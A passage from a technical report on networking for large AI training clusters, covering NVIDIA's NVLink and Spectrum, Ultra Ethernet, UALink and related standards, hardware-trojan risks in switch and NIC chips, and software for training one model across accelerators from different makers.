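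NVLink Fusion's list of partners has grown. Alcorn's *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* reported that Broadcom, AMD and Intel were all absent in 2025 and belonged instead to the group behind UALink, a rival open standard. NVIDIA now names Intel as a partner, along with Amazon, Arm, Samsung, Marvell, MediaTek and others. AMD and Broadcom are still absent, so Fusion doesn't help an operator who wants to use AMD's accelerators alongside NVIDIA's.

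NVIDIA has not announced a product that puts two makes of accelerator in one NVLink domain to train a model. d-Matrix, one of the newer NVLink Fusion partners, plans to join its own Raptor accelerators in one domain and run those racks alongside racks of NVIDIA GPUs for disaggregated inference, in which different chips handle different stages of answering a user. Fusion makes it easier to have racks of several makes in one building, with the same cooling and power supply, but each rack still holds only one make of accelerator.

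### Ethernet from the same supplier

Ethernet has quickly overtaken InfiniBand between racks. In late 2023 InfiniBand had more than 80% of the market for AI back-end networks, which carry training traffic, according to figures from the market-research firm Dell'Oro Group in ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). Dell'Oro's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) reported that by 2025 Ethernet had more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters. Sameh Boujelbene, who leads this research, attributed the change to larger clusters and supply shortages, which make customers want more than one vendor. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI are all adopting Ethernet.

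InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while Ethernet sales more than doubled, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). Dell'Oro thought much of the InfiniBand demand came from upgrades to existing clusters, and Ethernet kept about two-thirds of the market. Prickett Morgan (2026) noted in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* that many supercomputing laboratories and some AI centres may still prefer InfiniBand. But Ethernet extended its lead in the second quarter and more than doubled its sales again in the third, when Ethernet for scale-up networks also entered volume production, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026).

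Any company can build an Ethernet switch, and several do, which may help an operator who wants to mix suppliers. But NVIDIA is also one of the largest sellers of Ethernet switches, through its Spectrum line. NVIDIA and Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, together had about half of Ethernet switch sales in AI clusters in 2025.

These figures allow a rough estimate of NVIDIA's share of the whole market. If it had half of that joint share, it sold about a quarter of the Ethernet switches by value. Adding nearly all the InfiniBand switches gives

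1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

NVIDIA probably still made about half of all switch sales in AI clusters, down from more than 80% in late 2023. The move to Ethernet has brought in other suppliers, but far fewer than InfiniBand's decline alone would suggest.

NVIDIA also leads the wider market for data-centre Ethernet switches, with sales of $2.1 billion and a 21.5% share in the first quarter of 2026, according to *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) by IDC, another market-research firm. IDC said that NVIDIA led for the first time and that its sales had grown 193% in a year. This is hard to reconcile with IDC's earlier figures. IDC (2025) put NVIDIA's sales in the first quarter of 2025 at $1.46 billion, which implies growth of about 45%. For the second quarter of 2025, IDC (2025) gave NVIDIA a 25.9% share, higher than its share in early 2026. NVIDIA's position therefore seems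 to have been strong since early 2025, and the sudden rise in 2026 may come from a change in how IDC counted.

The other brands are less diverse than they look. Arista, which ranked third in AI clusters, and Celestica mainly use Broadcom's switch chips, so an operator who replaces a Celestica switch with an Arista one may get the same chip. Cisco, in fourth place, has its own Silicon One chips, but TSMC makes the latest of them, and it also makes Broadcom's and NVIDIA's.

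Part of Spectrum's performance also depends on using NVIDIA's NICs. Spectrum switches can spread the packets of one transfer over many routes, and NVIDIA's NICs put the data back in order on arrival. Another company's NIC can connect to a Spectrum switch because both use Ethernet, but the pair may not support this feature.

Meta is adopting Spectrum-6, NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switch, for a network that connects directly to Vera Rubin racks, according to Dotson (2026) in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*. In the same month, Arista named Meta as a partner for its own Ethernet designs. Because Ethernet is an open protocol, Meta can use both suppliers' switches, or change supplier later without replacing every NIC. But a cluster filled with NVIDIA accelerators, NICs and Spectrum switches is no more diverse than one with InfiniBand.

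### The argument over integration

NVIDIA argues that customers need a complete system and that buying the accelerator is only a small part of building one. Its *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* points out that a designer also has to find and test switches, build trays and racks, arrange cooling and manage many suppliers. NVLink has been in use for years, its racks are in volume production, and engineers can replace a tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. NVIDIA also claims that transfers between accelerators take a third as long over NVLink as over off-the-shelf Ethernet, with ten times the packet rate.

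NVIDIA compared two systems running a large DeepSeek model. At speeds of 70 to 100 tokens per second for each user, a rack that joins 72 GPUs by NVLink produced more than ten times as much text per GPU as an otherwise similar system with smaller NVLink domains. This is good evidence for large scale-up domains, at least for running models. But both systems came from NVIDIA, so the comparison isn't evidence that one company has to supply everything in a domain.

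The market figures support NVIDIA's case better. IDC attributes Spectrum's growth to the joint design of GPUs and networks, which it thinks rivals that sell only network hardware can't match. Wealthy, expert customers, including Meta, are choosing NVIDIA's switches although they could buy Ethernet switches from other suppliers. Limited supply may explain some of this, since Dell'Oro expected switches to remain scarce for at least another year or two.

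Critics object mostly to high prices and NVIDIA's control. The Next Platform argued that the industry needs a competitor to NVIDIA to bring down the cost of AI infrastructure, and that Fusion would not provide one because NVIDIA decides who may use NVLink and how. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) reported that Arista is promoting Ethernet both within and between racks, with partners including AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft. Arista has a commercial interest because it sells Ethernet switches, but Dell'Oro also expects Ethernet to dominate in both places, according to Converge Digest.

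In October 2026, NVIDIA responded to such criticism by contributing the designs of its Vera Rubin racks and compute trays to the Open Compute Project, which shares hardware designs across the industry. Other manufacturers can now build compatible racks, but the GPUs and NVLink switches inside them still come from NVIDIA, so this does not protect against a foundry-level trojan.

Neither side in this argument considers trojans, and the security case for integration is weaker than the commercial one. A single designer can test all the parts together and is clearly responsible for faults. But functional tests of a whole rack are no better at finding a rare trigger than tests of a single chip, and in NVIDIA's system one foundry makes the accelerator, the NIC and the switches.

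An operator who keeps NVIDIA's GPUs can still buy some of these parts from other suppliers. Ethernet allows another designer's NICs and scale-out switches, and if a different foundry made the NICs, the operator could arrange the cluster so that a leak would require both foundries to be compromised. No one else can supply the NVLink switch, and replacing it requires accelerators built for a different scale-up network.

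## Open network standards that would let suppliers be mixed

An operator who wants to avoid NVIDIA's network chips has to replace two networks. Between racks, ordinary Ethernet can already replace InfiniBand, and a newer standard, Ultra Ethernet, adapts Ethernet for training. Inside the rack, several standards compete to replace NVLink. UALink, the one most like NVLink, lost an important switch supplier in December 2026.

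### Ultra Ethernet

AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began work on Ultra Ethernet in early 2022. Their consortium had more than 100 member companies by the end of 2024 and published version 1.0 of the specification in June 2025. In *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) explain the choices behind it. They wrote much of the specification, so the paper is a good source on its purpose but less useful for finding its faults.

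Ultra Ethernet improves on RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which runs InfiniBand's way of delivering data over Ethernet. RoCE depends on every packet arriving in the order sent. To avoid losses, an Ethernet switch that is running out of buffer space signals its neighbours to pause, which can delay unrelated transfers. Each transfer also has to stay on a single path to keep its packets in order. InfiniBand's designers accepted such limits 25 years ago because computing power in network chips was scarce. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that designers now have more than 1,000 times as much computation available for each bit moved, so a NIC can handle late, lost and out-of-order packets itself.

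### Many paths, any order

A large network has several equally short paths between two machines. A switch chooses among them by applying a hash function to the packet's addresses, a calculation that always gives the same answer for the same input. All the packets of one transfer therefore take the same path, even if another transfer is using it and other paths are idle. If 16 transfers were each assigned at random to one of 16 equal paths, the chance that no two would share a path is about one in 880,000. In synchronous training, the slowest transfer holds up all the others.

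An Ultra Ethernet NIC adds a number, the entropy value, to the input of the hash and can change it with every packet, so that the packets of one transfer spread over all the paths. Two packets may still meet on the same link, but only briefly, and the switch's buffer can absorb that. The switches need no change, because they already hash the header field that holds the entropy value.

Packets that travel by different paths arrive out of order, so each one carries the full address in the receiver's memory where its data belongs. The receiving NIC writes the data there immediately, without waiting for earlier packets. It also records which packets have arrived so that it can report missing ones and ignore duplicates.

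Entire messages can also arrive out of order, which in a collective operation could put one piece of a gradient where another belongs. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2* (2026) describes how a library such as NCCL can prevent this. The sending library numbers the messages it sends to each machine, and the receiving library numbers its buffers in the same way. If message 8 arrives before message 7, the NIC puts it in buffer 8 and leaves buffer 7 empty. The receiving library can then read the messages in order, regardless of the order in which the network delivered them.

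### Congestion

A NIC has to work out how fast it can send without overfilling the switches. Ultra Ethernet's main method uses two signals. A switch with a long queue sets a mark in the packets passing through it, and the receiver reports the mark back. The sender also measures the delay between sending a packet and getting the reply. The mark arrives sooner but is only one bit, while the delay says more but is already out of date when the sender learns it. Together they give four cases:

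| Mark | Delay | Likely state of the network | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | A queue is building up | Keeps its rate |
| Yes | High | Congested | Cuts its rate sharply |
| No | Low | Spare capacity | Speeds up quickly |
| No | High | Congestion is easing | Speeds up gently |

In another, optional method, the receiver hands out credits, which are permissions to send. If four machines send to one receiver, it gives each a quarter of its capacity immediately, whereas the main method has to find the right rates by trial. But the receiver can't detect a bottleneck in the middle of the network, so Hoefler and colleagues recommend running both methods together in networks where the upper links can't carry everything the machines could send.

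A switch that would otherwise have to drop a packet can optionally trim it, which means cutting off the data and forwarding only the header. The receiver then immediately detects that the data is missing and requests it again, so the sender doesn't have to wait for a timeout.

### Which products support it

Ultra Ethernet is useful to an operator who wants to mix switch suppliers mainly because it requires little of a switch. The switch has to hash packets over several paths and mark them when its queues are long, which data-centre Ethernet switches already do. Trimming is optional, as are two link features, one that resends damaged packets and one that prevents overflow. Neighbouring devices negotiate the link features, so a switch that lacks them can still take part. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, Marvell's Teralynx T100, Cisco's Silicon One chips and NVIDIA's Spectrum could all carry the traffic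 in principle. The Arista racks that Cooney described in October 2026 use Ethernet with Ultra Ethernet features between racks.

The NICs are harder, because they implement almost everything new in the standard. Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* lists AMD's Pollara 400, which has many of the standard's features. AMD calls it "Ultra Ethernet ready", a weaker claim than conformance. AMD's faster Vulcano and Broadcom's Thor Ultra, both 800 gigabits per second, are newer designs for the same standard, so an operator can choose between at least two designers.

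NVIDIA has put its effort into a different protocol, MRC, which according to Lockwood it developed with Microsoft and OpenAI. MRC also spreads and trims packets, and it sounds very similar to Ultra Ethernet's transport. Broadcom (2026) lists both as options for scale-out networks. Having two protocols makes mixing suppliers more awkward. Switches can forward both, but the NICs at the two ends of a transfer have to use the same one. A machine with only MRC and a machine with only Ultra Ethernet would have to fall back on something older, such as RoCE, to exchange data.

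### Have different makers' products worked together?

There is little evidence yet that Ultra Ethernet equipment from different suppliers works together in a training cluster. When version 1.0 of the specification came out, the Linux Foundation's *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* promised interoperable standards and said that compliance programmes were in progress. BTW Media mentions products and demonstrations from AMD, Broadcom, Nokia and the test-equipment maker Keysight. *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a July draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposed common test procedures for training networks, including those that use Ultra Ethernet. But these procedures measure performance, and a network with only one make of NIC could do very well on them. There doesn't yet seem to be a public test in which NICs from two designers carry the same training run.

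Such a test would be useful because the specification runs to more than 560 pages and deliberately leaves room for makers to differ. It defines three profiles, or sets of features, and two NICs with different profiles negotiate to use only the features they share. Each maker may also devise its own way of choosing paths and detecting losses. Hoefler and colleagues warn that different ways of choosing paths may interfere with each other. A cluster with two makes of NIC could therefore deliver all its data correctly but more slowly than a cluster using either make alone.

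The specification is also still changing. According to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026), the July version corrects a fault that could occur when two NICs closed a connection and reopened it after losing a packet, and another that could make a link's credit count wrong. Conforming products have to adopt these corrections. The same release clarifies how a NIC calculates a value used in encryption. The consortium classes this as a wording change, but two designers who had read the old wording differently would have built NICs that couldn't decrypt each other's packets.

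Even if NICs from different suppliers worked together perfectly, NCCL and AMD's library might not. Ultra Ethernet standardises how a message gets from one memory to another, but not which message comes next in an AllReduce. The specification only recommends its message-numbering scheme, and it also describes a second scheme, in which the receiver writes the address of each free buffer into a queue at the sender. Libraries using different schemes could not exchange messages, even over identical NICs.

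### Encryption between NICs

Ultra Ethernet includes encryption as an option. A management program gives the same secret key to every NIC in a group called a secure domain. The sending NIC encrypts each packet with AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, and adds a 16-byte tag calculated from the key, the packet's contents, and the sender's and receiver's addresses. The receiving NIC recalculates the tag and rejects the packet if it doesn't match.

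AES-GCM becomes unsafe if two packets encrypted with the same key use the same starting value, so every packet carries a counter. Because all the NICs share a key, two of them could reach the same count. In the mode intended for training, each NIC avoids this by deriving its own working key from the shared key and an address.

The NICs must also replace their keys often. Hoefler and colleagues give a limit of between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on how cautious the security assumptions are. A NIC sending 800 gigabits per second in 4,096-byte packets sends about 24 million packets per second, so it would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the higher one in 17 minutes. The standard therefore lets NICs derive new keys automatically as the counter advances.

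Encryption adds 28 to 32 bytes to a packet, or less than 1% if the packet carries 4,096 bytes of data. The NIC needs a circuit fast enough to encrypt its traffic, and designers can license one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* promotes two such circuits from Rambus, which handle up to 1.6 terabits per second.

An operator should check where the encryption ends. MACsec, an older Ethernet method that many products support, protects only a single link. Each switch decrypts the packet when it arrives and encrypts it again when it leaves, so a trojan in the switch could read it. With Ultra Ethernet's method, the packet stays encrypted from the sending NIC to the receiving NIC, and the switches never hold the key.

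### What a malicious switch can still do

End-to-end encryption prevents the two worst things a trojan in a switch chip could do, which are to read gradients, activations or weights as they pass and to alter them. To alter them, the trojan would have to guess a valid authentication tag, at odds of one in 2¹²⁸.

But the switch still controls whether and when a packet arrives. A trojan could drop every packet from a certain date onwards. This does limited damage if the switches further up the network come from several makers, because NICs can avoid bad paths. In one scheme in the specification, senders give new packets entropy values that have come back in acknowledgements. A path that drops everything returns no acknowledgements, so senders soon stop using it.

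A trojan that only slowed training would be harder to find. If it delayed one packet in a million, it would still delay about 24 packets a second from a NIC sending at 800 gigabits a second, and each of them could hold up a collective operation. The operator would see a cluster running somewhat below its expected speed, as many clusters do. Buying two makes of switch would help here too, because the operator could compare the delays on paths through each.

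The trojan could also falsify congestion signals. Switches have to mark and trim packets in transit but don't have the key, so the tag doesn't protect the marks or the trimming. If the trojan delays packets and marks them, the senders detect a mark and a high delay, the second case in the table, and cut their rate sharply although the network is nearly empty. If it instead clears the marks when queues are long, the senders detect a high delay without a mark and speed up. Hoefler and colleagues acknowledge that these signals are unauthenticated and describe rules to limit the harm, such as forbidding a trimmed packet from opening a new connection.

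Finally, the switch can observe traffic patterns, because encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size, timing or destination. In Avesani and colleagues' small example, each accelerator sends 448 megabytes per update. An observer who measured this and recognised that the eight accelerators formed a ring could calculate the size of the gradient, 448 × 8/14 = 256 megabytes, and from that infer the size of the model. The observer could probably also tell when the operator restarted the run or saved a copy of the model. This information might interest a competitor or a government, but it is worth far less than the weights.

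### The NIC still has to be trusted

Ultra Ethernet's encryption does not protect against a trojan in the NIC, because the NIC reads unencrypted data from the accelerator's memory, encrypts it and holds the key. To make a leak require compromised chips from two foundries, an operator would have to add a second layer of encryption in the accelerator, so that the data is already encrypted when the NIC reads it.

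The shared key is also a weakness because every NIC in a secure domain has the key from which the others derive theirs. A trojan in one NIC could therefore, in principle, decrypt packets between any two machines in the domain. It would need copies of those packets, which a trojan in a switch could send it. Suppose the operator uses NICs from several makers and assigns each accelerator maker its own pipeline stages, so that no single make handles the whole model. One bad make of NIC and one bad make of switch could then expose traffic from stages that neither was meant to have access to. That traffic includes weights if machines within a stage fetch them from each other over the scale-out network.

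Smaller secure domains would reduce the danger. The operator could create one for each stage and one for each boundary between stages, and give each NIC only the keys it needs. The management program would then have more keys to issue and replace, and would itself become an attractive target.

Two makes of NIC can also contain the same licensed circuit. If both designers licensed their encryption circuit from Rambus, for example, a trojan in that circuit would be in both makes and would have access to the keys and the unencrypted data. A careful buyer would ask both designers where their encryption circuit came from.

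### UALink

Ultra Ethernet was designed mainly for links of 10 to 150 metres that carry large messages. Inside a rack, accelerators also make many small accesses to each other's memory, and Ultra Ethernet's headers are too long for these. A standard packet has 102 bytes of overhead: 18 for Ethernet framing, 20 for internet addressing, 8 for the port numbers, 12 for delivery and 44 to describe the operation. A packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data is therefore 98% data, but one carrying 64 bytes is only 39% data.

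UALink avoids this by treating the rack as one large memory, as NVLink does. The group behind it published the first specification in April 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* contrasts its simplicity with the bulk of Ultra Ethernet's. INTERNET Watch's *Scale-up Network（5）UALinkのレイヤー構造と、「Flit」単位の通信によるMemory Semantics* (2026) describes the standard as a stack of layers that carries memory operations, such as reads and writes, in flits, units of fixed size. A read passes through four layers:

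1. In the protocol layer, the accelerator issues the request, with the number of the target accelerator and the memory address.
2. The transaction layer packs requests and replies into flits of 64 bytes. Several short requests can share a flit.
3. The data link layer gathers these into larger flits of 640 bytes and adds a checksum. If one arrives damaged, the device at the other end of the link asks for it again.
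4. The physical layer sends the bits over serial links adapted from Ethernet, at up to 200 gigabits per second per lane.

The switch reads the target's number and forwards the request, and the reply comes back in the same way. All flits are the same length, so the switch can find the start of each one with a simple circuit and a short, predictable delay. The specification allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one domain, about 14 times as many as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack. It also includes optional encryption between accelerators, so an operator would not have to trust a UALink switch with the contents of memory.

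UALink reuses Ethernet's wires and signalling, but its flits are not Ethernet packets, so an Ethernet switch can't forward them. A native UALink network therefore needs its own switch chips, which somebody has to pay to develop.

### Ethernet inside the rack

The other approach is to shorten Ethernet's headers until Ethernet is good enough for memory accesses. Broadcom, a former UALink backer, published such a design, Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), in 2025. An accelerator collects several small operations for the same destination and sends them in one Ethernet packet, so they share one header. If 16 accesses of 64 bytes each shared a packet with a 102-byte header, 91% of the packet would be useful data, even before the header was shortened. Each operation may have to wait briefly while the accelerator collects others.

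ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) is a joint effort within the Open Compute Project, started in October 2025 by companies including AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA itself. It covers packet format and switch behaviour, but not how accelerators express a read or a write. Broadcom's overview places ESUN in the network layer and lists several transports that can run above it, including Broadcom's own SUE-T, a version of RoCE from Meta, and UALink over Ethernet.

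UALink over Ethernet carries UALink's memory operations in Ethernet packets, so operators can use Ethernet switches while the accelerators behave much as they would on native UALink. HPE's version of AMD's Helios rack, announced in December 2025, uses this approach, with a scale-up switch built around Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. The first large rack to use UALink's operations therefore depends on switch chips from Broadcom, which also designed UALink's main rival.

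| Standard | Network | What it fixes | Who makes or plans switch chips for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra Ethernet | Scale-out | Delivery between NICs | Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell and NVIDIA make Ethernet switches that could carry it |
| Native UALink | Scale-up | Everything from the memory operation to the wire | Marvell, until December 2026; Astera Labs and Upscale AI have announced plans |
| SUE-T | Scale-up | Delivery between accelerators | Broadcom |
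| ESUN | Scale-up | Packet format and switch behaviour | Broadcom; Marvell has plans |
| UALink over Ethernet | Scale-up | UALink's operations inside Ethernet packets | Broadcom; Marvell has plans |

TSMC makes the newest Ethernet switch chips for Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell and NVIDIA, so adopting these open network standards does not by itself add a second foundry.

### Marvell cancels its UALink switches

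For most of 2026, Marvell was the best hope for native UALink. Zacks, an investors' news service, reported that Marvell planned switches of 115 and 57 terabits per second, covering both UALink and ESUN. Samples were due in Marvell's 2027 financial year, which ends in early 2027, and volume production in 2028.

In an interview reported in *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！* (张, 2026), the Marvell executive Dave Lazovsky called UALink's memory operations inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets. Inside the rack, he said, some customers preferred Ethernet, others preferred UALink, and one was deploying a network of its own design. He expected domains to grow from 144 accelerators to about 576.

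Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches in December. Shilov (2026) reported in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* that the company would focus on UALink over Ethernet and other Ethernet products for the rack. Marvell's chief executive said on its earnings call, "as they say in the networking business, Ethernet always wins".

Lack of customers is a more plausible reason than lack of money, since Marvell's sales had grown 51.9% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026). Lazovsky had said in the same interview that about four companies make up more than 75% of the market for data-centre infrastructure. With so few buyers, a switch chip can be left without customers if one or two change their minds. Ethernet is the safer investment because a maker can sell much the same chip for several networks.

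AMD is less affected than it may appear, because Helios can already run UALink's operations over Ethernet. AMD is also a partner in Arista's new rack designs, which use ESUN for the scale-up network. UALink will therefore probably be used as a set of memory operations that run over other companies' Ethernet switches. Astera Labs and the start-up Upscale AI could still produce native UALink switches, but they would have to persuade accelerator designers to support a network that a much larger supplier has just abandoned.

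The change gives operators more suppliers to choose from, because more companies design Ethernet switches than would ever have designed UALink switches. But the same switch design may now be used both within racks and between them. If an operator uses Tomahawk 6 for both networks, a single trojan in that chip could stop both.

### Three meanings of "open"

Suppliers call all these standards open, but the word can mean three different things.

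"Open" can mean that anyone may read the specification, as is true of Ultra Ethernet, UALink and SUE. This has some value for security, because outsiders can look for mistakes in the design and other designers can learn how to build a compatible chip without a rival's permission. But a public specification, which InfiniBand also has, does not show that anyone else has built such a chip.

"Open" can also mean that several companies make each part. Ethernet switch chips easily meet this test. Ultra Ethernet NICs are starting to, since both AMD and Broadcom make them, but public evidence that the two work together in training is lacking. Scale-up networks are further behind. SUE-T depends on Broadcom's switches, and Marvell's exit leaves native UALink with two prospective suppliers, neither of them large. The number of makers is unlikely to grow quickly, whatever the standard. Marvell expects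 the next gains in switch chips to come from faster SerDes and better packaging, and few companies are good at either (Liu, 2026, *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development*).

In the strongest sense, mixing suppliers means that accelerators from different designers share one scale-up domain, for example four of AMD's and four of Google's working on the same layer. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this in public. Broadcom describes a scale-up domain, with 128 to 512 or more accelerators, as "homogenous". Open network standards would cover only part of what is needed. For two makes of accelerator to use each other's memory, their designers would also have to agree on how to translate addresses, the order in which writes become visible and which number formats can be added in place. The accelerators would also need a common library of collective operations.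 A designer has little reason to do this work to benefit a competitor's chip.

The missing demonstration hardly matters for limiting a trojan, because an operator worried about one maker's chips would keep them in their own racks anyway. It would matter more to someone who wanted to avoid NVIDIA's prices, or to replace failed accelerators with another company's without replacing the rack.

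## Dividing one training run among unlike chips

An operator who fills some racks with AMD's accelerators and others with NVIDIA's must solve two software problems before all of them can train one model. The accelerators have to exchange data even though their makers' libraries don't work together. Each one also needs a share of the work that suits its speed and memory, because in synchronous training the fast chips wait for the slow ones. Researchers have solved both problems well enough for runs on more than 1,000 accelerators, but the layout they found easiest needs every supplier's chips for every training step.

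### Copying through the host or sending directly

The simplest way to connect two makes of accelerator is through the host, the server's own processor. The host copies data from the accelerator into the server's main memory and sends it to the other server, whose host copies it into the second accelerator. This works with any make, because every accelerator can exchange data with its host. Gloo, an open-source communication library, uses this method. But the copying is slow. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two copies between accelerator and main memory took more than 3.8 times as long as two copies within accelerator memory.

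The faster way is RDMA straight from one accelerator's memory to the other's. NVIDIA's and AMD's libraries both do this, but a program running on the accelerator controls the transfer, and that program runs only on its own maker's chips. HetCCL, a library from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, moves the control to the host and leaves the data on the direct route:

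1. The sending accelerator copies a piece of the data, usually 4 megabytes, into a buffer in its own memory that the NIC may read.
2. A program on the host tells the NIC to send the buffer.
3. The receiving NIC writes the piece into a similar buffer in the second accelerator.
4. The second accelerator copies it to where it belongs.

While the NIC sends one piece, the accelerator copies the next. The host program puts a placeholder in the accelerator's queue of work so the accelerator doesn't start a calculation before its data has arrived. This requires only basic functions that practically every maker provides, such as reserving and copying memory. HetCCL supports accelerators from eight makers.

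Wang and colleagues report 17 to 19 times Gloo's bandwidth between unlike accelerators, but only a little over six times in their test of simple transfers from one accelerator to another. Their version of Gloo also used RDMA between the hosts, so the gain came mainly from avoiding the copies.

Training sped up much less than the transfers did. HetCCL made each step 9.1% shorter than Gloo did for a 3-billion-parameter model on 24 accelerators, and 16.9% shorter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 48. If transfers became at least six times as fast but steps became only 16.9% shorter, the accelerators spent at most about a fifth of each step waiting for transfers with Gloo.

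Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with H2, their system at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. On average, direct transfers between unlike chips had about a tenth the delay of transfers through the host. But when the researchers switched a run on 1,408 chips to the slower route, each step took only 10.1% longer, because the chips could keep computing during most of the data transfer.

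That small penalty matters for security because, on the slower route, the host could encrypt the data before the NIC reads it, so the accelerator wouldn't have to. The operator would have to trust the host's processor instead, but that processor could come from a different foundry, since Intel fabricates many of its own server processors. The full penalty would probably be higher than 10%, because Tang and colleagues did not encrypt anything and used the slower route only between pipeline stages. Chips of the same make still exchanged gradients through their own maker's library.

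### Adding up gradients across makes

Pipeline parallelism only requires the accelerators to move data between them, but data parallelism also requires them to add their gradients together. Normally the library does the adding with a small program written for each kind of chip. Writing one for every make of chip is a lot of work, and some manufacturers don't give outsiders the tools to do it.

HetCCL avoids this by using the addition functions already in each maker's library. Suppose two accelerators from maker A hold the gradients (1, 5) and (2, 6), and two from maker B hold (3, 7) and (4, 8). The correct total is (10, 26).

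First, the chips of each make add up their gradients using that make's library and divide the result between them. A1 then holds the first subtotal, 3, and A2 holds the second, 11. B1 holds 7 and B2 holds 15.

Next, chips of different makes exchange subtotals. The 7 from B1 has to be added to the 3 in A1, but HetCCL sends it to A2, where the place for the first number is empty. The library for make A then treats this as an ordinary case of two of its own chips holding different values for the same number, and adds 3 and 7 to get 10. In the same way, HetCCL sends the 11 from A2 to B1, and the library for make B adds it to 15 to get 26.

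Finally, the makes swap the finished sums and distribute them to all their chips.

HetCCL divides the cluster into *C* groups, usually one per make of accelerator. Each group sends the others a total of only 2 × (*C* − 1)/*C* times the size of the gradient, however many accelerators there are. This is the formula for a ring, with whole groups in place of single accelerators. With two groups, each sends as much data as the gradient contains.

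The detour slows communication somewhat within each make. To measure this slowdown without the effect of unlike hardware, Wang and colleagues divided 32 identical NVIDIA GPUs into two groups and treated them as different makes. AllReduce ran at 59% of the speed of NVIDIA's own library, and operations that only move data ran at 97%. With chips of two different makes, AllReduce reached at most 71% of the speed of the slower make's library.

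Running AllReduce at 59% of the speed of NVIDIA's library would seriously slow tensor parallelism, which needs an AllReduce every few milliseconds. The slowdown is tolerable for data parallelism, which needs only one per update. If combining gradients took 5% of a step with NVIDIA's library, it would take about 8.5% of the original step time at the lower speed.

### Balancing the pipeline

Tang and colleagues avoided adding gradients across chips from different makers by using only one type of chip in each pipeline stage. Data and tensor parallelism stay within a stage and use the chip maker's own library.

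Faster chip types get more layers. The types with the most memory take the early stages, which have to store activations for several portions of the batch until gradients come back from the later stages. If a stage still runs out of memory, its chips can discard activations and recompute them when needed, though this takes extra time.

To choose a plan, H2 estimates how long a step takes:

*T* = the largest value, over all stages *i*, of *b* × *cᵢ* + *uᵢ* + α × (the sum of *cⱼ* over all the other stages)

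Here *b* is the number of portions, called micro-batches, that each pipeline processes per step. Stage *i* takes time *cᵢ* to process one micro-batch forwards and backwards, and time *uᵢ* to update its weights at the end of the step. The last term is the time a stage spends idle while the pipeline fills and empties. The value of α is 1 for the ordinary schedule and 0 for some newer schedules that fill nearly all of this idle time with other work.

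Suppose a model with 24 layers is trained in a two-stage pipeline. The first stage runs on a fast chip that takes 1 millisecond per layer for each micro-batch, and the second runs on a slow chip that takes 2 milliseconds. There are 16 micro-batches, and updating the weights takes negligible time.

| Layers on the fast and slow chip | Time per micro-batch | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 12 and 24 ms | 16 × 24 + 12 = 396 ms |
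| 16 and 8 | 16 and 16 ms | 16 × 16 + 16 = 272 ms |
| 14 and 10, because the fast chip has room for only 14 | 14 and 20 ms | 16 × 20 + 14 = 334 ms |
| 16 and 8, with the fast chip recomputing activations | 21.3 and 16 ms | 16 × 21.3 + 16 = 357 ms |

Splitting the layers equally leaves the fast chip idle half the time. Giving it twice as many layers as the slow chip shortens each training step by almost a third, but only if they fit in its memory. If they don't, the best option here is to move two layers back to the slow chip. Recomputing activations to save memory would take longer, because it repeats the forward pass, which is about a third of the work.

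Using fewer micro-batches also makes the pipeline less efficient. With 4 instead of 16, the balanced pipeline takes 4 × 16 + 16 = 80 milliseconds, or 20 per micro-batch instead of 17, because the extra 16 milliseconds for filling and emptying it is spread over fewer micro-batches.

A real cluster has far more possible plans than this, but H2's search took between 0.6 and 12 seconds. Balancing the work mattered more than the route the data took. On 1,408 chips, dividing the work uniformly lengthened each step by 26.4%, while sending data through the host lengthened it by 10.1%.

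### What 104% means

In the main test, Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of each of four types, which they call A, B, C and D without naming the makers. They first trained the model on each group of 256 chips separately, with a batch of 2 million tokens.

| Type | Memory per chip | Tokens per second per chip, alone | What the chips did to save memory |
|---|---|---|---|
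| A | 96 GB | 136.9 | Nothing |
| B | 64 GB | 143.7 | Recomputed activations |
| C | 32 GB | 46.2 | Recomputed activations |
| D | 32 GB | 99.5 | Moved some data to main memory |

When each of the four groups trained its own copy of the model, they processed a total of about 109,000 tokens per second. When all 1,024 chips trained one model with a batch of 8 million tokens, they processed about 114,000 tokens per second, or 104% of that total.

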